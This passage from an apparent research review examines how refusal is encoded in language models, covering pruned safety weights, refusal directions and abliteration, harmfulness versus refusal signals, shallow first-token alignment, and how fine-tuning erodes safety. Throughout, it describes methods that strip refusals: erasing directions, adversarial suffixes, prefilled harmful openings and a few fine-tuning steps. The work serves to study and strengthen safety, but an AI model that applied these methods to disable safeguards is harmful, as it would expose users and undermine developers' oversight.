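In a more relevant test in the paper's appendix, the models wrote answers and a separate classifier judged whether they were safe. Disabling the heads in Llama-2 7B cut accuracy on the commonsense questions from 41% to 24%, but the share of safe answers only fell from 100% to 99.6%. Two other models lost about a third of their reasoning accuracy, and their safety rates rose slightly. So disabling the heads made the models less accurate but barely changed how safely they responded to harmful requests, though "safe" here includes incoherent text as well as refusals.

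It is less clear that the disabled heads were reasoning heads. Hu and colleagues chose them from layers where the reasoning probes scored little better than chance. The 11 layers contain 352 heads, and each probe was tested on about 300 examples, so the best tenth would score around 54% or higher by chance alone. The selection may have been close to random, and disabling any 35 early heads might have hurt the models' commonsense answers. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would settle this.

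The requests were also blatantly harmful, so a keyword filter and a thoughtful judge would agree on them. Disguised requests would have been a better test. The experiment shows only that a model can lose much of its ability to answer commonsense questions and still avoid harmful answers to plain requests, which is a narrower claim than its conclusion. That result fits the thin-layer reading, but it also fits the intermediate view, because the model may recognise harm through knowledge that these questions don't test.

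### Ten datasets and ten sets of weights

All of these studies assume there is a particular set of weights to find. If so, the set should not depend much on which harmful requests the researchers use for scoring. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this by running four published methods on ten datasets each. For each method, one dataset came from the original study and the other nine were new samples of the same size. For three of the four methods, the new samples came from a different collection of harmful requests.

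They measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of weights that appear in all the sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. The invented weights from earlier can illustrate it. Suppose three datasets give these safety lists:

- Dataset 1 selects A, B, C and D.
- Dataset 2 selects A, B, C and E.
- Dataset 3 selects A, B, D and F.

Datasets 1 and 2 share three of five weights, for an overlap of 0.6. All three datasets share only A and B out of six weights, so the three-way overlap is 0.33. Adding a dataset can never raise the overlap, because it can't add to the shared weights or reduce the total. Subtracting the utility list (A, B, C and G) from each dataset's list leaves D in the first, E in the second, and D and F in the third. The three-way overlap is then zero, because the three lists had shared only weights that ordinary tasks also use.

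Something similar, if less extreme, happened in the real models.

| What the method selects | Overlap across ten datasets | Overlap after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, scored by change in loss | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Single weights, scored by change in a layer's output | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Whole neurons | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Entries in a newly trained weight update | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |
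| Consecutive layers | No stable set found | No stable set found |

(The two kinds of weight scoring come from Wei and colleagues and count as one method.) Li and colleagues call the overlaps low to moderate and conclude that current techniques don't reliably identify a stable region. That is fair if the standard is 1.0, the overlap that a fully dataset-independent region would reach. But the baseline for no region at all is the overlap between random sets. For ten random sets, each with 1% of a model's weights, the expected overlap is less than one in a billion billion, and even 0.28 is far above that. An overlap of 0.28 also means that at least 28% of the weights in each of the ten sets are common to all of them, so the sets share a substantial core, although the rest varies with the dataset.

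The drop after subtraction is stronger evidence against the usual account. Removing the same utility weights from all ten sets lowers the overlap only if it removes a larger share of the weights common to all ten than of the total. These shared weights must therefore be disproportionately ones that ordinary tasks also need. For whole neurons in Llama-2, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The part of the network that serves safety alone, which the well-known small percentages measure, is also the part that varies most with the choice of data.

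The 0.01 in the fourth row calls for more caution than the other figures. The method in that row trains a small update to the model on each dataset, as the product of two matrices, and selects the largest entries of each matrix. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so two updates could change the model in the same way and still share almost none of their large entries.

The layer method has two stages, and only the second failed. In the first, the researchers compare activations for harmful and harmless prompts layer by layer. In all four models, and with all ten datasets, the activations for the two kinds of prompt began to diverge over roughly the same middle layers. In the second stage, the researchers try to find the exact block responsible for safety by scaling the weights in a candidate block up or down and counting how often the model then refuses harmless questions that sound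 alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they built two counters. One of them, a GPT-4 judge, agreed closely with human labels, so miscounting is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. When they switched to other sets of alarming but harmless questions, the results pointed to different layers, and in Llama-2 refusals peaked at several separate points instead of one. The models begin to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at a consistent depth, but the experiments did not identify a single block of layers where refusal happens.

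### Why the sets differ

Noisy scores must account for some of the disagreement. The scores for single weights are estimated from 128 examples, so a weight just above the cut-off with one sample can fall just below it with the next. Even samples from the same collection, with nearly identical content, gave sets that overlapped less than expected. Better scores might find a more stable region. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, 2026, a different Qi from the one who studied the first tokens of answers) offers a newer way to choose the weights. Updating just 1% of the weights cut attack success in unaligned models by more than half. This shows that the chosen weights are an effective place to install safety, but not that they are the only one, since other weights might be equally effective.

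The disagreement follows the content of the data, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Some of the weights that appear critical to refusal seem to be specific to particular kinds of harm. For whole neurons in Llama-3, the overlap fell by only 3.3% when the tenth dataset added came from the same collection as eight of the others, but by 23.7% when it was the original study's dataset. Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs. For single weights, the more similar two kinds of harm were in meaning, the more their critical sets overlapped, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. However, five kinds of harm give only ten pairs to compare, and the correlations for whole neurons were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

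Redundancy is another possible explanation, and Li and colleagues mention a version of it in which other neurons take over when a region stops functioning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, show that this can happen with further training. They gradually removed critical neurons and recovered safe behaviour through other parts of the model. But redundancy already present in the original model fits poorly with the pruning results. If the model had a complete backup for refusal, it would still refuse after one set of weights was deleted. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues and of Li and Kim, deleting one small set was often enough to stop the model refusing.

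A chain of necessary steps explains both observations better than a backup route does. Suppose refusal depends on ten steps in sequence, all of which must work. Removing any one of them ends refusals, so ten studies could each correctly identify a different critical step, with no overlap. Orgad and colleagues found that two pruning procedures produced similar behaviour while selecting almost entirely different weights, as we would expect from a chain. On this account, low overlap is compatible with a single, well-defined mechanism that extends beyond any one critical set.

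The remaining possibility is that there is no separate safety region, only general machinery that refusal uses in its own way. Ponkshe and colleagues argue for this most directly. They had found that the main directions of alignment training boost mathematical and harmful learning alike, but this left open whether the harm could still be filtered out. So they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and the gain in mathematics fell too. When they repeated the weight comparisons layer by layer, they found no layer that separated mathematical from harmful learning. A model trained for safety by a different method gave the same results.

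They also tested whether harmful prompts occupy their own region of activation space. If so, two collections of harmful prompts should overlap more with each other than either does with a collection of mathematics problems. In some models, however, a harmful collection overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful collection.

This is good evidence against a large, self-contained safety region, but weaker evidence against a small one. Ponkshe and colleagues compare dominant directions, the ones that account for most of a weight update or most of the variation in activations. A narrow component could decide whether a model refuses while contributing very little to either. There was also sometimes little safety to locate. Their aligned Llama-3.2 1B, for example, already scored 2.80 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 before any harmful fine-tuning.

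Their result is compatible with the rank experiment by Wei and colleagues, which found directions whose removal hurt refusals but preserved accuracy. Wei and colleagues discarded everything that refusal shared with ordinary answers and showed that removing what was left still broke refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues kept the shared part and showed how large it is. Both results could occur in a model where refusal relies mostly on general-purpose components but also passes at some point through a few components of its own.

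None of these studies tested whether deleting weights selected with one set of requests also stops the model from refusing a different set. Wei and colleagues scored their weights and tested their deletions on requests from the same collection, while Li and colleagues compared which weights each dataset selected, not the effects of deleting them. An experiment could score weights on drug requests alone, delete the top ones after subtraction, and then ask the model about fraud. If it still refused, the critical weights would be specific to particular topics. If it complied, the weights selected with different datasets would be different points at which the same mechanism can be broken.

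## Evidence from changing activations

Researchers can change a model's activations while leaving its weights intact. Deleting weights can only remove something from the model, but changing activations can either strengthen or suppress a signal. This lets researchers test whether the signal is sufficient for refusal, as well as whether it is necessary.

### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction at the tokens that the chat format places between a user's request and the model's answer. By that point, the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. The direction is the difference between the average activations for two sets of requests:

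r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The difference r is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing r by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6). The projection of an activation onto this direction measures how far the activation extends along it. For a harmful request with activation (6, 2), the projection is 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.

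Erasing the direction means subtracting that much of it from the activation:

(6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6)

The new point has a projection of zero. A harmless request at (2, −1) has a projection of 1, and erasing the direction moves it to the same point, (1.2, −1.6). The two requests differed only along the refusal direction, so the rest of the network now receives the same input for both. Adding r has the opposite effect, moving the harmless request from (2, −1) to (6, 2), where the harmful request was.

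Erasing the refusal direction from a model with 4,096 dimensions would leave the other 4,095. Two requests that now match along that direction could still differ along many others, and some of those differences could carry information about harm.

### What the direction controls

Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in 13 chat models by erasing the direction. When they added it instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. So the direction passes both tests, at least under the conditions of this experiment.

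The system prompt matters most for Llama-2. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the 70-billion-weight model with its direction erased complied with 62.9% without a system prompt, but only 4.4% with its standard one. The 7-billion-weight model's compliance fell from 79.9% to 22.6%. Qwen 7B complied with about three-quarters either way. Li and Kim saw a similar contrast in Llama-2 after they removed its safety units. So with a system prompt, Llama-2 can still refuse without the direction that seemed to control its refusals.

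Results for recent models are mixed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models after abliteration, which is slang for removing refusals in this way. The newer model in each pair kept from 1 percentage point less refusal to 37 points more than the older one.

One test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model uses the refusal direction by itself, rather than only responding when experimenters change it. They added a string of characters after harmful requests that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The string lowered the projection onto the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the string. The test covered only one string and one small model, but it shows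 that the direction varies with refusal when nobody has edited the activations.

### Control without judgement

None of this shows that the direction contains the model's judgement about a request. The direction could control every refusal without assessing any request, like the gate in the voting machine.

Averaging makes the problem worse, because the difference between the two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests. An aligned model refuses most of the harmful set and answers most of the harmless one, so the direction might represent harm, a decision to decline, or the first words of an apology. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. The yoga answer is just as ambiguous. Adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga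 as dangerous, or it may have forced a refusal for which the model then produced a plausible reason.

A single direction can also collect contributions from many components. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced these contributions in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The ten most important attention heads supplied 45% of the refusal-specific signal from attention, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Feed-forward layers supplied 38% of what the network wrote at the point of decision. Yet *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that interfering with one neuron was enough to stop most refusals in seven models of up to 70 billion weights.

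### Cones of directions

Subtracting two averages gives only one direction for each place in the network, so it can't show whether other directions would work equally well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They found that refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models depends on cones of directions with up to five dimensions.

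A cone is the set of directions made by adding a few basic directions together in any non-negative amounts. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the quarter of the plane between them. Any direction inside a refusal cone should suppress refusal when researchers erase it and cause refusal when they add it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this on 256 directions sampled from each cone. The effects became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models, where some directions had little effect.

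The cones are evidence against the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, but refusal is still very compact, since five dimensions out of 4,096 is only about 0.1%.

Two directions in a cone can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. In the earlier example, (−0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), so erasing either one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at the point of erasure. But every later layer computes its contribution from the altered activations, so it may contribute less along the second direction than it otherwise would. Wollschläger and colleagues found that when they erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in later layers.

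They therefore adopted a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if erasing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They trained several directions to meet this standard as closely as possible. Each still affected refusal, though the effect declined as they added more. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several directions together suppressed more refusals than erasing one, and erasing four or more suppressed more than erasing the difference between averages.

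Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms. If so, these mechanisms, like the pruned weights, aren't complete backups for one another. Their effects are closer to additive. For example, if a model refuses whenever the sum of several signals exceeds a threshold, losing one signal would let some harmful requests through, and losing more would let more through. But the researchers trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they admit may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

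The same experiments offer evidence on whether erasing refusal also damages honesty. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, erasing the direction barely changed scores for knowledge, science and mathematics. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The compact-encoding reading predicts this drop if refusal and truthfulness share mechanisms. Arditi and colleagues suggest instead that scores fell because the questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse. When Wollschläger and colleagues used their own directions in seven models, the loss was 40% smaller on average, so much of the original loss came from an imprecise direction. The remaining loss could reflect a real link with honesty or a direction that is still too imprecise.

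### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline safe requests, such as a question missing a crucial detail or a request to describe what they had for breakfast. To compare the 11 kinds of refusal mentioned earlier, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Six kinds concerned safety, content policy or professional advice, four concerned missing abilities or unclear requests, and one concerned harmless requests that the model mistakenly refuses.

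Joad and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 66 to 53 degrees. They emphasise how different the directions are. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine close to zero, so a value of 0.5 also indicates a lot of overlap.

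Such an overlap could arise if each direction were the sum of a shared part and a specific part of equal length, with all of these parts perpendicular to one another. Any two directions would then have a cosine of exactly 0.5. But the overlap doesn't prove that the shared part is about refusal. For ten of the 11 directions, the researchers drew the harmless prompts from the same pool, so anything unusual about that pool would appear in all ten.

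The effects of adding the directions were much more alike than the directions themselves. The researchers tested 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. Adding almost any of the directions pushed refusal above 90% in both groups. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal to only 65–70% in Llama-3 8B and left it at about 50% in Qwen 7B. The effects can't differ much when a model refuses nearly everything, but weaker additions also produced broadly the same balance of correct and mistaken refusals.

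The way the model declined did vary with the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led to answers stressing that it was not human, and the direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Directions from requests for professional advice produced disclaimers.

Erasing directions revealed differences that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests it had been declining for lack of ability or information. They then computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal. Erasing it ended 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, while erasing directions from single kinds mostly ended far fewer. The exact percentages are hard to interpret, because erasing a direction from a core set of safety requests ended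 only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama in this last test, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test. Still, the mixed direction clearly had a broader effect in all three models.

To explain these results, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break each activation into a few active features from a very large set. For each kind of refusal, they identified the features that were active much more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly answered. A small core of features recurred across the 11 kinds, while many specialised features, such as one for legal disclaimers, occurred in only one or a few. Each refusal direction could therefore be a different mixture of the same core and some specialised features. Adding any of these mixtures would strengthen the core and cause a refusal, while the specialised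 features would determine the refusal's style.

Whether the core represents harm or only refusal matters for both readings. The core is also involved when requests are merely unclear, which suggests a general mechanism for refusal. But many of the labels that a language model gave the recurring features referred to harmful or prohibited content. Some features received labels about harm on one set of requests and labels about the model's abilities on another, so the labels may partly describe the requests rather than the features. The work covers only models with about 7 to 9 billion weights.

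### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Researchers need cases where harmfulness and refusal diverge to tell the two apart. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared these with the usual cases at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the entire prompt, which includes the formatting after the request.

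At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, and the same request resembled harmless ones that the model accepted. The researchers looked at these two points because removing the formatting tokens after the request made models refuse much less often, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

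Zhao and colleagues used the two points to get two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the directions was only about 0.1. But adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things.

They therefore devised a task in which a judgement of harm calls for an agreeable answer. After describing what a user wants, the prompt asks whether this could cause harm and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

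| What the user wants | Unaltered answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer as we would expect if it represented harm. The refusal direction produces "No" for both requests, even though that is wrong for the one about the bomb. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the refusal direction pushes the model towards words of refusal without changing its judgement of harm.

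The task shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. If that direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, the answer about the cake would stay "No" even if the judgement had changed. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post about the paper made the related point that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by drawing out words that mean refusal.

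A partial replication is also a reason for some caution. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama-3.1 8B, an initial effect disappeared when a stricter test compared the direction with random directions of the same strength.

Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts written to get around refusal greatly weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. The model then complies even though its activations still mark the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to keep the two signals together, reports that some types of attack suppress refusal and others suppress harmfulness. When the harmfulness signal is suppressed, the failure occurs before any decision to refuse, so a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing would not help.

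The same division helps to explain why refusals vary so much between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful requests into 13 languages and erased a direction they had computed from English. Refusal weakened in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked too, and directions from different languages were roughly parallel, so the models seem to use much the same refusal mechanism across languages. Yet the unaltered Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba.

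Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker recognition of harm, since the activations for harmful and harmless requests were often less distinct in languages other than English. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found that a classifier could still detect harm from the activations in some languages where the models often complied. In those cases, the information was present but apparently didn't trigger a refusal.

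### What remains when refusal is gone

If a model still registers harm after researchers suppress its refusals, it has some concept of harm. This is consistent with the thin-layer reading, because the base model could have learned a rich concept of harm from its training text, and safety training could then have added a crude filter that never uses it.

The evidence that the harmfulness direction can cause refusal is therefore more informative than the evidence that it survives. When Zhao and colleagues added that direction to harmless requests, the models refused them. This suggests that refusal depends on the model's recognition of harm, as the intermediate view holds. They also found that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of harm while refusal directions are more uniform, as we would expect if many ways of recognizing harm triggered a single refusal mechanism.

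If the strong compact-encoding reading is right, erasing the refusal direction should also impair moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson tested this, and the results differed between models. In OLMo-3, refusal fell from 25% to zero on the test requests, while accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). In Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604. Erasing random directions left accuracy at about 0.747, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the loss.

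A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests that led to opposite judgements, and copied activations from one request into the model's processing of the other. This changed the signals for both refusal and moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that distinguishes moral from morally neutral text, and measured how much of each change remained.

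| Model | Change in moral judgement that remained | Change in refusal that remained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 66% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 79% | 85% |

In OLMo-3, copying a single harm direction moved refusal about as much as copying the full set of moral directions. Refusal in that model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and very little on the model's other representations of right and wrong. In Llama-3.1, refusal depended on about as broad a range of moral content as moral judgement did.

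So OLMo-3 fits the intermediate view, with a small switch connected to a limited form of recognition. Llama-3.1 is a better example of compact encoding, because its refusal and moral judgement seem to share machinery. Both conclusions are provisional. The OLMo-3 comparison used only 42 pairs of requests, and a confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. OLMo-3 also refuses unusually little, even when a request is plainly meant to cause harm. The Llama-3.1 result depends partly on which layer the researcher examined.

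Llama could also have lost accuracy because erasing the refusal direction made it too ready to approve of conduct, without affecting what it understands about right and wrong. Zhao and colleagues had found that this direction can push a model towards negative answers. Researchers could check this explanation by phrasing half the questions so that "yes" expresses disapproval. A bias towards agreement would then make Llama approve too often on one half and disapprove too often on the other, while damaged judgement would affect both halves alike.

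## Evidence from the first words of an answer and from brief fine-tuning

Most of the activation studies examined a model after it had read a request but before it began to answer. A language model predicts each token from everything before it, including its own answer so far, so the first words of an answer also affect the rest. According to Qi and colleagues, Llama-2 7B chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to one set of harmful requests. If safety training does little more than make such openings likely, that might explain both why refusal depends on so few weights and why a little further training can remove it.

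### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. If p is the aligned model's probability for a token and q is the base model's, then

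KL = sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose there are only two possible first words, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.79

Further into the answer, the aligned model might give two tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 where the base model gives each 0.5, a divergence of only 0.005.

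In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The experimenters measured it at each position after supplying the harmful answer up to that point. The low later values are their main evidence that alignment changes the models little beyond the opening tokens.

The contrast is less sharp in a newer model. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and 0.5 later for Llama 3.1 8B. If it stayed at 0.5 for 300 tokens, they would add 150 to the total, compared with 9 from five opening tokens at 1.8. Some of the later difference is probably style, since instruction tuning also changes how a model formats its answers. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned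 model did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

But style can't account for everything alignment changed. Bach and colleagues penalised those tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models, which exaggerates whatever alignment had changed. Attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. If alignment had left the model unchanged after the opening, there would have been nothing to exaggerate. The fifth token is still early in an answer, though, so this result is better evidence about the few words after the opening than about the hundredth word.

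Qi and colleagues also tested whether base models would continue a refusal that had been started for them. The Llama-2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests when it answered freely, 16.4% when its answer had to start with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the longer opening, the rate for the Gemma 7B base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. So the base models could already continue a refusal, presumably because their training text contained many refusals, and safety training only had to make them begin one at the right times.

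This explains how a small change could be enough, but forcing the opening words bypasses the harder task of identifying which requests to refuse. The experimenters made that selection, and a base model made to start with "I cannot" would presumably refuse a request for a pancake recipe too. An aligned model has to identify those requests itself, and the KL measurements don't show how much of the network is involved in doing so.

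### Why training changes the opening most

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to how training distributes corrections. The loss for an answer is a sum with one term per token. The activations at an early token affect the prediction of every later one, so they receive corrections from many terms in the sum, while those near the end receive few. Bach and colleagues add that later tokens depend on longer contexts, and that the training signal weakens as it passes through them.

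This explanation is probably incomplete. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a large correction from an early token also changes the weights that produce later tokens. Something else must explain why the later predictions change so little.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose that the later tokens simply have little to teach. They call a model autoregressively consistent if, after the first few tokens of a text, it gives high probability to whatever continues that text in the same vein. Their argument runs as follows:

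1. For each token in a training answer, the correction to the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gave it.
2. A base model rarely opens with a refusal. If it gives the first word a probability of 0.05, the correction is 0.95.
3. After "I cannot fulfill your", it may give "request" a probability of 0.95, so the correction is only 0.05.
4. Training therefore changes the opening a great deal and the rest very little, even though the training example contains the whole refusal.

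The same reasoning applies to preference training, which also lowers the probability of harmful answers. Once a harmful answer has begun, the base model predicts the rest with high confidence, so preference training also makes only small corrections there.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for a base model that is almost certain of every later token. They then measured the probabilities in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests with both refusals and harmful answers. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5, which they present as a softer form of their assumption. At 0.5, any model satisfies their bound on how strongly training can move the predictions. The direction of the argument still holds, because a correction of 0.5 is smaller than one of 0.95. But later corrections may not be negligible, especially when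 an answer has hundreds of later tokens.

Qi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that may explain as much. People rarely write training examples in which an assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised. The model therefore gets very little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer.

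Lyu and colleagues also found that when they inserted a short harmful passage after many tokens of refusal, the model could continue harmfully. Distance from the start is therefore not the essential variable. The model tends to continue whatever kind of text it is in the middle of, so a safe opening protects the rest of the answer only because nothing normally interrupts it.

### Recognition of harm late in an answer

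A model that continues a harmful answer might have stopped detecting the harm, or it might still detect the harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* provides evidence on this question through an experiment that inserted an assistant marker partway through an answer.

The experiment would not have found growing signs of harm without the marker. Harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart at the last token the model had written as the answers got longer, but simple classifiers separated them with over 99.5% accuracy at the inserted marker. This held in models from several families, including OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. So the information is available throughout the answer, but the model seems to collect it mainly at the tokens where safety training taught it to decide whether to refuse.

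High accuracy is less impressive when a classifier sees 500 tokens of a harmful answer, which give it far more to go on than a disguised request does. The behavioural results are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after researchers supplied 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When they reinserted the marker, without any further training, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 such tokens. The model must therefore have kept the ability to recognise the harm and to refuse, and needed only the marker to trigger both.

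In a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, the classifiers still detected nearly all the harm, but reinserting the marker restored fewer refusals. This weak connection between recognising harm and refusing is consistent with the intermediate view. The results also indicate that the switch operates at particular places in the text.

### A few examples can weaken refusal

Brief fine-tuning can also break that connection. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training, and that ordinary examples sometimes weakened it as well. In the later experiment where six training steps undid most of Llama-2 7B chat's refusals, the attack success rate reached 22.4% after two steps and 76.4% after four.

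The model's probabilities for the first tokens of the answers changed the most during those steps. An aligned model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so training on one produces a large correction. Once a harmful answer has begun, the rest is already fairly likely, so its probabilities need to change little.

More recent measurements also show that fine-tuning on harmful data weakens safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples caused widespread failures on three safety tests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that an answer starts with a refusal in five models. Harmful fine-tuning cut it from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

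Results for ordinary data vary much more. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 100 ordinary examples with no harmful content. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on an ordinary programming task, and attack success rose from zero to only 12.4%.

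The training method seems to matter more here than the number of examples. When Guo and colleagues trained only a small added update to Llama's weights, attack success was 2.4% after the same 100 examples, lower than before training, and 44.8% after 5,000. Full fine-tuning also damaged Llama's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of nearly a third of its margin over guessing. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so Qwen is the clearer example of a model that lost its refusals but kept most of its other abilities.

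The choice of fine-tuning examples affects how badly safety is damaged, but ordinary examples that conflict little with safety can still cause most of the damage. Guo and colleagues tested the suggestion that a few unusual examples do the harm by pulling the weights in a direction opposed to safety. When they selected the 100 examples that pulled least in that direction, attack success in Llama still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection.

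### Freezing the safety-critical weights

A natural explanation is that fine-tuning happens to overwrite the few weights that refusal depends on. If so, freezing those weights (holding them fixed while the others train) should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B chat by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and then fine-tuning on ordinary examples.

| Share of all weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
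|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The second row is the most informative. In the pruning experiments, the weights whose deletion ended refusals came from roughly the top 5% by safety score, so the first 9.6% to be frozen should have included nearly all of them. Freezing them made no difference. Even with two-thirds of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples did almost as much damage as with none frozen.

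Li and Kim reached the opposite conclusion, that freezing safety-critical units preserves safety. They froze whole neurons and channels, and fine-tuned only on ordinary data. In both versions they froze the safety units, along with either the top 6% or all of the units that serve both safety and ordinary tasks. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage it rated most harmful.

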